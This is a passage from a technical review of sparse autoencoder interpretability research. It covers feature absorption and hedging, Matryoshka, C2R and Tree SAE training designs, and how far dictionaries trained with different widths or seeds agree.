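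$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so the objective favours full absorption. (Here $d_2$ is longer than 1, but the penalty also falls throughout if the length of $d_2$ is fixed.) The construction also shows that an ordinary encoder can produce the values that absorption requires, which Dorrell's theory does not settle.

An entry with a single linear threshold can leave out one particular word, "short", because that word has components of its own, such as its meaning, which the encoder can subtract. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves when a single ReLU entry can fire on every activation in a set and on no others. Roughly, no weighted average of activations inside the set can equal a weighted average of those outside it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, an encoder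 should usually be able to exclude a few words.

Chanin and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data with four known features at right angles to each other. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder learned the absorbing pattern. They then relaxed these assumptions.

In the first variation, the parent feature's strength varied between inputs. The child entry writes the two features' directions in a fixed ratio, so it can't match these changes, and the parent entry fires weakly to make up the difference. When both features had strength 1, the parent entry fired at 0.22. It fired at 0.12 when the parent feature's strength was 0.9, and didn't fire when that strength was 0.75. Because of this partial absorption, a parent entry's value can be far below the strength of the feature it is supposed to track.

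In the second variation, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent entry still fired when both were present, but only at 0.67. Absorption now has a cost, because the child entry writes some of the parent's direction even when the parent is absent, which adds a squared error of $\delta^2$. If the child occurs alone with probability $p_{01}$, the total loss in the setting above is lowest at

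$$\delta = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\, p_{01}}$$

or at 1 if this is larger. When the child is with the parent 95% of the time, the best $\delta$ is $9.5\lambda$, so absorption is complete once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.105. A toy model with the same 95% overlap showed this effect when a higher penalty silenced the parent entry completely.

Absorption doesn't depend on the penalty term. It also appeared in a BatchTopK autoencoder, where turning off the parent feature lets another feature fire in its place, which improves the reconstruction.

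Forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights prevented absorption in toy models. To stay inactive on $a_1 + a_2$, the parent entry needs an encoder direction such as $a_1 - a_2$. With shared weights, its decoder direction would also be $a_1 - a_2$, so it would output that direction instead of $a_1$ when the parent occurs alone. Autoencoders with shared weights recovered the true features even when ten of them had to fit into nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was then imperfect.

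The word "absorption" also has a nearly opposite use. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a parent with $k$ children active at once, each with direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the shared part and $r_i$ is specific to the child. They speak of absorption when a single parent entry replaces all the children. If each active entry costs $\lambda$, coding the children separately costs $\lambda k$, while coding only the parent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent is therefore cheaper when

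$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

The alternative, which *HiPACE* calls child coding, uses entries that each contain the parent's direction, and no parent entry fires. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. When only one child is active, as when a token is a single word, the threshold is infinite, so the parent alone is never the more efficient code.

### Groups that come apart and labels with exceptions

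Absorption makes the relation between parent and child undetectable by any measure that relies on features firing together. If the general feature in the earlier example stops firing on the 25 tokens it shared with the specific one, their overlap coefficient falls from 1 to 0, and their Jaccard index and co-activation also fall to 0. Clustering by co-activation would therefore put "short" and "starts with S" in different groups, even though both indicate that the first letter is S. Causal similarity also misses this relation.

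Comparing decoder directions works better in the derivation, where $a_1$ and $a_1 + a_2$ have a cosine of about 0.71. It would probably fail for the real pair, because feature 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, so most of its direction represents something other than the letter.

A mismatch between encoder and decoder is a more promising sign of absorption. The child's decoder direction contains some of the parent's, but the parent's encoder does not respond to it. In the derivation, $e_1 \cdot d_2 = 0$ although $d_1 \cdot d_2 = 1$. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use this asymmetry to detect absorption, and perhaps use absorption to recover a model's hierarchies, but they note that the asymmetry can have other causes. Researchers could also compare how each feature affects the output when it fires, since features 6510 and 1085 both support the answer "S".

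These failures also affect labels, because researchers usually name a feature after the examples that activate it most, and those don't include the tokens on which it wrongly fails to fire. The label "starts with S" for feature 6510 therefore has undocumented exceptions. In a graph of how the model spells "short", the node with that label would be missing, and a node labelled "short" would take its place. A group that covers the whole concept would need the main feature plus one for every absorbed word, so describing a model's behaviour may take many more features than expected, as Chanin and colleagues warn. They are also concerned about using learned features to monitor a model for bias or deception, where there is no list of correct answers to reveal the gaps.

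Another of their experiments shows how this could affect attempts to control a model. They set the main feature for a word's first letter to zero and switched on the main feature for another letter. In the best dictionaries, for layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer, but the effect was complete for some words and absent for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since setting a feature to zero does nothing if it was already zero.

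### The probe as a yardstick

The absorption rate compares learned features with a category that people chose, but the model may use different categories. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, points out that "is letter L" might really be "is capital L or is lowercase L". The absorption metric allows for this case by accepting several main features per letter, but it can't allow for every way a model might divide up the alphabet.

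Zhang, Lin and colleagues count any set of inputs as a concept, including the set on which a learned feature fires. By that definition, feature 6510 perfectly detects "starts with S, except for certain words", and its exceptions are errors only relative to the human concept "starts with S". Whether they also misrepresent the model depends on whether the model treats "short" differently from "snake".

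The deletion test suggests that the model doesn't treat "short" as an exception, at least when spelling, because the part of the "short" feature that mattered lay along the probe direction that works for other S words. This is good evidence of a shared direction but doesn't prove that the model has a single feature, since a probe fitted to thousands of words could be averaging several similar directions. The evidence that the dictionary causes the exceptions is stronger. Absorption rates change with dictionary width and sparsity even when the model is the same, and absorption occurs in toy data where the true features are known.

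The two versions of the metric can also disagree. Dvořák applied both to whether a word is capitalised. The version based on the probe's direction found a single dominant substitute feature for 12% of 130 candidate tokens, compared with 3% for random directions. The version that checks the model's answers found none in 727 candidate tokens for Gemma 2 2B and 273 for the larger Gemma 2 9B. The larger model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91% of the time, and the same check found absorption for spelling at the same layer, so neither a weak model nor a broken test explains the zero. Dvořák suggests that the dictionary spreads capitalisation over several features, so the model may not rely on the one that contributes most along the probe's direction. This result covers only one property in one family of dictionaries. In the spelling task, the rate reported by the answer check rose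 from 1.1% to 3.0% as the model's accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, so a low rate can also mean that the model is bad at the task.

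## Dictionaries trained to preserve general features alongside specific ones

Splitting and absorption both let a dictionary lower its loss by having specific features supply a general feature's direction. Several groups have therefore changed the training to penalize losing a general feature or leaving gaps in it. Their dictionaries score much better on the first-letter tests, but there is less evidence that the hierarchies match anything in the network.

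### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues call their design a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, after the Russian nesting dolls. They put the entries in a fixed order and choose several prefixes, for example the first 2,048 entries, the first 6,144, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Each prefix must reconstruct the activation without the entries that come after it. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix sizes, training minimises

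$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b_d - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|^2$$

plus a small term that revives entries that have stopped firing. The earliest entries take part in every reconstruction, so they reduce the loss most if they are useful on many inputs. The later entries take part only in the larger reconstructions and can specialise.

The parent and child from the absorption derivation show why gaps increase a prefix's error. Suppose the smallest prefix contains the parent entry but not the child entry. When both features are present, the activation is $a_1 + a_2$ and the parent entry fires at $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the degree of absorption. The squared error of the prefix is then $1 + \delta^2$, so full absorption doubles it from 1 to 2. In an ordinary dictionary, the child entry would supply the rest of the activation.

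On artificial data arranged as a tree, a standard autoencoder's parent entries stopped firing when their children were present, while the nested autoencoder's parent entries kept firing. Bussmann and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 65,536 entries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 40 active entries per token, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the nested dictionary and 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK one. The nested dictionary needed an average of one feature per first letter, while the ordinary one needed three. The nested dictionary explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. When more entries were active, the model predicted text about equally well from either dictionary's reconstructions, so the lost variance seems to have little effect on its predictions.

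The nested features also have less in common with one another. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second, smaller dictionary on the decoder directions of the first. Using about four entries per direction, it explained 55% of the variance in an ordinary dictionary's directions but only 42% in a nested one's. We would expect this gap if the nested dictionary contained fewer composites. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses synthetic data with known features, found that Matryoshka dictionaries recovered those features best among the designs it compared. Matching-pursuit autoencoders, which choose entries one at a time to fit what earlier entries left unexplained, had the best reconstruction, so good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether a dictionary has found the right features.

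### Hedging in the inner levels

The smallest prefix is in effect a very narrow dictionary, so it is prone to feature hedging, in which the entry for one feature also picks up part of a correlated feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when a dictionary has too few entries for both features, because approximating both can give a smaller reconstruction error than representing one perfectly.

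The size of the effect is easy to work out for a dictionary with one entry. Suppose two features at right angles each have value 1 when present. If there is no sparsity penalty, the error is smallest when the entry points in the direction along which the activations vary most. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the variances of the two features' values and $c$ their covariance. The entry is then tilted away from the first feature, towards the second, by an angle $\theta$ with

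$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2c}{v_1 - v_2}$$

(for $v_1 > v_2$). In one of the toy experiments, a parent was present on 25% of inputs and its child on a fifth of those. This gives $v_1 = 0.1875$, $v_2 = 0.0475$ and $c = 0.0375$, so $\theta$ is about 14 degrees and the entry should contain a quarter as much of the child's direction as of the parent's. Chanin and colleagues found about this ratio in both the encoder and the decoder. The formula also predicts no blending for independent features and a negative component for features that occur together less often than chance, and the experiments showed both.

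When two features were only mildly correlated, either a stronger sparsity penalty or a second entry removed the blend. When one feature implies the other, as a child feature implies its parent, a stronger penalty doesn't help, because the blended entry fires no more often than a pure one would. A second entry makes absorption possible in that case, so changing the dictionary's width replaces one distortion with the other.

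To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 entries to trained dictionaries and continued training. If an old entry had contained part of a feature that now had its own entry, its decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. The difference was much larger for dictionaries with 4,096 entries or fewer, but was still above zero at 65,536. Random directions are a lenient comparison, because learned directions probably lie where activations vary most, and ordinary drift in training may too. The decrease with width is therefore stronger evidence of hedging than the difference remaining above zero. In one case, a new entry represented stylesheets in web pages, and the old entry that lost the most of that feature's direction represented the HTML attribute "rel",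 which pages use to link stylesheets and other files.

Absorption subtracts some of the child's direction from the parent's encoder, and hedging adds some. Chanin and colleagues propose balancing these opposite distortions by multiplying each prefix's loss by a weight $\beta_m$. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0 for the inner prefix produced absorption and a very large weight produced hedging. At 0.25, the two distortions nearly cancelled and the dictionary was almost perfect.

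On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka dictionaries that gave each prefix about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one did better than both ordinary dictionaries and standard Matryoshka ones on tests of splitting and of how well single features identify concepts, and absorption remained low. Larger weights on the smaller prefixes worked better in one test, which involved removing a spurious property from a classifier, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain why.

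A single weight also can't suit every child feature. When the three children were present in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases, the best single weight still left some hedging of the most common child and some absorption of the rarest. Bussmann and colleagues had tried putting more weight on the full dictionary, which improved the model's predictions from the reconstructions but made absorption worse.

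### A penalty that looks across inputs

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces splitting and absorption to the usual sparsity rules, which apply to each input separately. These rules do not reward a dictionary for using the same entry for the same concept on different inputs. Its remedy, cross-sample consistency regularisation, adds a penalty that depends on an entry's values over a whole batch.

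Suppose a general feature is present on 100 tokens and a specific feature on 25 of those, both with value 1 and with directions at right angles. If the specific feature's dictionary entry absorbs the general feature, the general entry fires on only the other 75 tokens, and the specific entry fires at $\sqrt{2}$ on its 25. The ordinary sparsity penalty and TopK both favour this arrangement.

C2R instead squares each entry's values, adds them over the batch and takes the square root. For entries $j$ and $k$ this gives

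$$S_{jk} = \sqrt{\sum_x f_j(x)^2} + \sqrt{\sum_x f_k(x)^2}$$

Keeping both features now costs $\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{25} = 15$, while full absorption costs $\sqrt{75} + \sqrt{50} \approx 15.7$, so the preference is reversed.

However, the cheapest solution lies between these two. Let $A$ be the sum of the general feature's squared values on tokens without the specific feature, and $B$ the sum of the specific feature's squared values. The penalty is lowest at

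$$\delta = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{A/B}}$$

which is 0.37 in this example. Jin and colleagues present the same expression as a condition, since the penalty reduces absorption only in pairs where $\delta$ is above this value. They found that 88.1% of absorbing pairs in their dictionaries met it, and the others were only slightly absorbed. The median of $A/B$ was about 82, which puts the minimum near 0.10. The penalty should therefore keep absorption low in a typical pair, but it doesn't favour removing it completely.

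Applying this to every pair would merge unrelated concepts. Jin and colleagues therefore apply it only to each entry and the entry with the most similar decoder direction, and multiply it by the square of their cosine similarity. As a side effect, training can lower the penalty by moving similar directions apart. OrtSAE, an earlier design, penalises similar directions directly, much as Till had suggested. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 entries and 100 active per token, Jin and colleagues obtained these averages over five training runs:

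| Design | Absorption rate | Features per letter | Mean cosine with closest feature | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

The last column would be 1 if replacing the activation with its reconstruction left the model's output probabilities unchanged. C2R cut absorption by about two thirds without lowering this score. Matryoshka cut absorption further but lowered the score slightly. There was little splitting to reduce because the ordinary dictionary already used barely more than one feature per letter.

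The advantage of C2R over OrtSAE is uncertain here, because their 95% confidence intervals for absorption overlap. The advantage was larger on Llama 3 8B, where the absorption rate was 0.041 for C2R and 0.098 for OrtSAE, though Matryoshka still had the lowest rate, at 0.035. The penalty may also act weakly on some real cases of absorption. The "short" feature had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S. If its cosine with the main S feature is similar, squaring it would reduce the penalty on that pair to about 1.4% of its full strength, and the two features might not be nearest neighbours.

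### A tree inside the dictionary

Neither Matryoshka training nor C2R specifies which feature is the parent of which. Researchers have usually inferred this from firing patterns, treating one feature as the child of another if the second is nearly always active when the first fires. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can link unrelated concepts. One feature for times, such as "today" and "morning", also fired weakly on political words, so a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" appeared to be its child. Another feature, which had no clear meaning, fired on about 20% of all tokens and so seemed to be the parent of many others.

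Their own design assigns each entry either a parent in an earlier layer of the tree or no parent. A child's value becomes zero whenever its parent is inactive:

$$f_c^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

As in a Matryoshka dictionary, the first layer must reconstruct the activation alone, the first two layers must reconstruct it together, and so on. This encourages a parent feature to supply part of what its child's inputs have in common. Training reassigns children that have stopped firing to parents with a large accumulated error per existing child.

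The gate rules out complete absorption within an assigned pair, because the child can fire only when its parent is active. It also builds in the kind of pair that Dorrell showed to be unstable under the standard objective. However, a parent can still fire very weakly, and an entry elsewhere in the tree can absorb some of the parent's cases.

Cao and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 24,000 entries on layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 32 to 80 active entries per token. Tree SAE did about as well as Matryoshka on splitting and absorption, and both did better than an ordinary TopK dictionary. Tree SAE's features overlapped slightly more than Matryoshka's, but its reconstruction was better than Matryoshka's or TopK's. Features with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they mostly covered different cases. The main drawbacks were many dead entries and some pairs that still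 made no sense.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether parents and children are related in meaning. For each child, they trained a probe to predict when the child fires and took the probe's direction as the true direction of the child's concept. A pair passed if the decoder directions of both parent and child were among the five in the dictionary closest to the probe's direction. Tree SAE had far more passing pairs than the other designs. This makes accidental pairs like times and politics less likely, but it isn't independent evidence about the model, because the probe learns the concept from the dictionary's own firing pattern and the training loss already encourages parents to align with that concept.

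### Whether the learned trees are meaningful

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* compares six designs, including the Matryoshka design of Bussmann and colleagues but not C2R or Tree SAE. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 6,100 entries on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4. For most designs, they built the hierarchy after training, using 500,000 images for CLIP and DINOv2. They linked a parent feature to a child feature if the parent was active in at least 90% of the child's cases, giving more weight to cases where the child fired strongly. They then removed small fragments, features with very many children, and links that duplicated a longer path.

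They scored the result on separate images. Some scores measure meaning, such as whether a child responds to a more uniform set of images than its parent and whether siblings are similar. Others measure firing, such as how often an active parent has an active child and whether their values rise together. As a check, they applied the meaning scores to ImageNet's human-made hierarchy, where children were more specific than their parents in 94% of links.

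An ordinary TopK dictionary already organized features well by meaning. About a third of its features on CLIP fitted into the hierarchy, and child features were usually more specific than their parents. But the activation strengths of parents and children were poorly related. The researchers call this soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Every design had many groups with this pattern.

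Features in the Matryoshka design of Bussmann and colleagues fired more consistently than those in TopK. But on CLIP they were mostly abstract, and children were more specific than their parents only about as often as expected by chance. Another design, H-SAE, has a fixed tree of 361 parents with 16 children each. Its parents and children fired together reliably, but the children were almost never more specific, so imposing a tree does not ensure that its branches are meaningful. For example, one parent responded to scenes of nature and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to either.

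A related Matryoshka design, which nests the number of active entries instead of the width of the dictionary, produced the deepest hierarchies. On CLIP, the researchers flagged about 1,700 of its features as potentially redundant, which is about half of the features in the hierarchy. The average Jaccard index between siblings was 0.32, compared with 0.02 for both TopK and the design of Bussmann and colleagues. Most of the overlap was below the top level, so some of the apparent detail there may consist of near-duplicates.

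Some branches of this hierarchy are easy to understand, such as one that divides chickens into roosters, hens and eggs. Another groups swimming pools with billiards under "pool". That is a poor way to classify objects, but it may describe CLIP accurately, because CLIP learned from images paired with text. Whether a hierarchy makes sense to people therefore doesn't settle whether it reflects the model.

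### Whether the hierarchy belongs to the model

Nested training can produce a general feature from data that has no hierarchy. Suppose the two features in the hedging formula are equally common and positively correlated, but neither implies the other. Then $v_1 = v_2$ and $\theta$ is 45 degrees, however weak the correlation. A prefix with one entry would minimize its reconstruction error by blending the features equally, and the entry would fire when either was present. If later entries distinguished the two, the dictionary would appear to contain a parent with two children. A strong sparsity penalty might prevent this.

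Fragmentation scores can also improve when a dictionary gets worse. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of features instead of only nearest neighbours, absorption fell from 0.059 to 0.026. But the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.10 to 0.57, and the reconstruction preserved less of the model's output.

Another weakness of hierarchies built from firing patterns is that they partly reflect the data. If nearly every photograph of a tennis racket also shows tennis, a tennis feature will be active most of the times the racket feature is, even if the model represents the two separately and never uses the relation between them.

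Tests that have known answers or measure effects on the model's output are more informative, and their results are mixed. Bussmann and colleagues also tried their design on models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers can list the relevant features of the board. The design did about as well as others when few entries were active and slightly worse when many were. Jin and colleagues used RAVEL, a test that changes selected learned features and checks whether the model's answers about one attribute change while its answers about others stay the same. C2R scored about the same as an ordinary BatchTopK dictionary, even though it had much less absorption.

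Both C2R and Matryoshka did better than the ordinary dictionary at removing one property from a classifier without disturbing another. This shows that they separate concepts more usefully. But the classifiers were trained on the model's activations, so the result does not show that the model itself uses the hierarchy.

If a hierarchy belonged to the model, separate training runs should also find it. The hierarchies learned from CLIP had similar sizes and depths across three random starting points, but this doesn't show that they contained the same parents and children. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that nested training does not guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity levels.

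## The same model decomposed by different dictionaries

If a dictionary's entries were the model's own features, a second dictionary trained on the same activations should contain the same entries. Several groups have tested this by keeping the model fixed and changing only the dictionary's width or only its random initialization. Many features in one dictionary have no close counterpart in the other. These features are not necessarily artifacts, because the same structure can have several equally good descriptions.

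### Moving features between dictionaries of different widths

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether dictionaries find a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight dictionaries, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and compared them using a method they call stitching.

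A reconstruction is a sum with one contribution per feature, so a researcher can insert a feature from one dictionary into another and see what happens to the error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the sum now counts it twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues use decoder directions as a shortcut. They call feature $i$ of the larger dictionary novel if

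$$\max_k \,\langle d_i^{\text{large}}, d_k^{\text{small}} \rangle < 0.7$$

and a reconstruction feature otherwise. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries they lowered the cutoff to 0.4, because that value better predicted the change in error. Two directions can therefore count as similar when they are 45 degrees apart in one model and 66 degrees apart in the other.

Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 are novel relative to the dictionary with 768, and the other 879 resemble at least one feature in the smaller dictionary. By these counts, most of the extra features represent new directions and relatively few split old ones, at least between the two narrowest dictionaries. Adding all 657 novel features to the smaller dictionary cut its squared error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have cosines of only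 about 0.3. When it fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 above its usual level, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller dictionary is therefore missing information, like the dictionaries that lacked features for many London boroughs.

Reconstruction features have to replace features in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues link every pair of features whose cosine similarity is above the cutoff, then replace the smaller dictionary's features in each connected group with the larger dictionary's. These swaps almost always reduce the number of active features per input. An earlier forum post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, reports that hybrids built from several dictionaries outperform ordinary dictionaries with the same number of features, but the hybrids tend to have more features active, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

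Some connected groups show ordinary splitting, where one feature in the smaller dictionary corresponds to two in the larger. In others, a single feature in the larger dictionary is close to several in the smaller one, as a composite like "blue square" would be to both "blue" and "square". These groups therefore don't form a tree, and neither did the links Bricken and colleagues traced.

### Breaking decoder directions into parts

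To look for composites directly, Leask and colleagues trained a second dictionary, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries. (Bussmann and colleagues later used the same test on nested dictionaries.) The meta-SAE has 2,304 directions $u_m$ and approximates each decoder direction as a sum of about four of them:

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_m g_m(d_i)\, u_m$$

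Here $b$ is a constant offset and $g_m(d_i)$ is the value of part $m$. For a feature that fires on "Einstein", the active parts represent science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Each part also appears in other features, and a language model labels it by reading descriptions of all the features that contain it and summarising what they have in common.

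The parts capture much of a feature's meaning. When Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and five candidate features, it picked the right one 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resemble features that an ordinary dictionary of similar width learns directly from the activations. Replacing each part with its nearest counterpart from such a dictionary and retraining the encoder made the approximation only slightly worse. Many features in the large dictionary are therefore close to combinations of features in a small one.

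However, the parts explain only about 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remainder could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Some parts are more like associations than components, such as the "Californian cities" part of a feature for the Android operating system. Bricken and colleagues' conjecture also predicts shared parts, since a model with its own Einstein feature might well place it near the features for other scientists if they have similar effects on the next word. The "capital E" part could also come from absorption, which would put the first-letter direction into a feature for a specific word.

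The experiment shows that the decoder directions can be decomposed as vectors, but not that the model represents Einstein by adding up these parts. The meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity, which may influence the parts it finds. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found better units, and recommend trying several dictionary widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Changing only the random seed

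Dictionaries of different widths inevitably disagree somewhat, because they have room for different numbers of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the width fixed at 32,768 features. They trained TopK dictionaries on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

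Features in a dictionary have no natural order, so comparing two dictionaries starts with matching their features. The Hungarian algorithm pairs each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. Paulo and Belrose ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

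Only 42% of the features passed the matching test. The cosine similarities formed a high group and a low group, and using each feature's nearest neighbour instead of a one-to-one partner hardly changed the result. For a dictionary with about 131,000 features on Llama 3.1 8B, 30% passed. Agreement fell as dictionaries got wider or had more active entries, and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even with similar numbers of active entries. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause, because allowing more active entries reduces absorption but also reduces agreement.

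The training method makes a large difference. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same width, 94% of features had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Their dictionaries used ReLU and were mostly narrower, and they ignored encoder directions when matching features and allowed several features to share a counterpart. Neither percentage, then, depends only on the language model.

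Features without a close match in another run are often easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given its description could predict where it fired with about 87% accuracy. The algorithm paired it with a feature that fired on characters inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. On average, though, features that appeared in more runs had more accurate descriptions.

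Perhaps each dictionary has room for only some of the model's features, and each run learns a different selection. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in another run, about 1% would lack a counterpart after eight more runs, since $0.58^8 \approx 0.013$. But across the nine dictionaries Paulo and Belrose trained, about 35% of features appeared in only one. The chances must therefore be very unequal, with some features appearing in nearly every run and others hardly ever recurring. The features that fired least often were the least likely to recur, although some that never recurred fired often.

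Too little training data partly explains why dictionaries have few features in common. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction quality came close to the reference much earlier, so two dictionaries can reconstruct activations almost equally well while sharing few features. More data did not consistently reduce absorption. Paulo and Belrose trained their dictionaries on 8 billion tokens, so a shortage of data is unlikely to fully explain their result.

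### Matching features in fractions

One-to-one matching handles splitting badly. If one dictionary has a single base64 feature and another has three that cover the same tokens, only one of the three can be matched to it, and the other two count as unshared. Suvorikova and colleagues instead allow a feature to match several others in different proportions. They use optimal transport, a method for moving material from one set of places to another with the least total effort.

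The material here is energy, the average square of a feature's value. Feature $j$ of the first dictionary has a share $a_j$ of that dictionary's total:

$$a_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}{\sum_i \mathbb{E}[f_i^2]}$$

Feature $k$ of the second dictionary has a share $b_k$, calculated in the same way. In their experiments, the cost of moving one unit from $j$ to $k$ depends on the features' normalised co-activation:

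$$c_{jk} = 2\big(1 - \rho(j,k)\big)$$

It is 0 for features that always fire in proportion and 2 for features that never fire together. A transport plan is a table of nonnegative numbers $P_{jk}$ whose rows sum to $a_j$ and whose columns sum to $b_k$. Suvorikova and colleagues choose the plan that minimises

$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b)$$

The second term measures how far the plan is from spreading each feature's energy over the other dictionary in proportion to the shares $b_k$. With a small positive $\varepsilon$, the best plan is unique and easy to compute. At that plan, the first term, the total transport cost, measures how much the dictionaries differ, and $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the fraction of feature $j$'s energy that the plan assigns to feature $k$.

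Suppose a broad base64 feature fires with value 1 on 100 tokens, and a second dictionary covers the same tokens with three narrower features that fire on 60, 30 and 10 of them. If these are the only features involved, the plan has to assign 60%, 30% and 10% of the broad feature to the three narrow ones. Their co-activations with the broad feature are about 0.77, 0.55 and 0.32. Together they account for all of the broad feature's energy, although none is a close match on its own.

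Absorption gives a different pattern. Take the earlier example of a general feature on 100 tokens and a specific one on 25 of those, and suppose that the first dictionary keeps them separate while the second has full absorption. The absorbing feature then has an energy of 50 before normalisation. With no entropy term ($\varepsilon = 0$), the cheapest plan is:

| From the first dictionary | To general feature (75) | To absorbing feature (50) |
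|---|---|---|
| General feature (100) | 75 | 25 |
| Specific feature (25) | 0 | 25 |

The absorbing feature receives 25% of the general feature's energy, exactly the fraction that the second dictionary has absorbed. In a complete dictionary, thousands of features share the same energy, so the fractions are harder to interpret.

Suvorikova and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries with only 64 features on a very small language model of children's stories. Feature 21 in one run and feature 13 in another both fire most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the plan assigns 98.75% of feature 21 to feature 13, but this makes up only 54.76% of feature 13. Since both percentages describe the same amount of energy, feature 13's share of its dictionary's energy must be about 1.8 times feature 21's share of its own. A yes-or-no match between the two features would hide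 the fact that almost half of feature 13 corresponds to something else.

Suvorikova and colleagues also measured which features account for the disagreement between runs, using dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 features on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger story model. They ranked the features by energy on separate text. The strongest features, which together held half of the energy, accounted for only 16–29% of the transport cost, while the weakest, which together held a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28–40%. The runs therefore agree better on the features that contribute most to the reconstruction than on the many weak or rare ones. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that features which fire rarely tend not to recur.

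These transport costs depend on the text used for the comparison. Disagreement between the smallest model's dictionaries was about 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals, but the larger models showed no clear difference in a comparison with ten seeds. The entropy term also makes the cost nonzero even when a dictionary is compared with itself. The transport plan is based on firing patterns, so it does not reflect effects on the model's output.

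### Training for agreement and counting duplicates

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the disagreement between dictionaries to the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes all the feature values in one pass, and they are usually not the best ones for the current dictionary. In a test on synthetic data, the values from a TopK dictionary had a correlation of 0.86 with the true values. Recalculating them for each input without changing the dictionary raised the correlation to 0.95. Poor values during training also lead to poor updates of the decoder directions.

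ConSDL has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the nonnegative feature values that minimise the usual combination of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. The penalty makes the values too small, so a second step keeps the same active features and adjusts their values without the penalty. Training then updates the decoder directions and repeats the process. An extra term penalises pairs of features that fire on the same input and have very similar directions. Because of the search, training takes roughly ten times as long as for a TopK dictionary.

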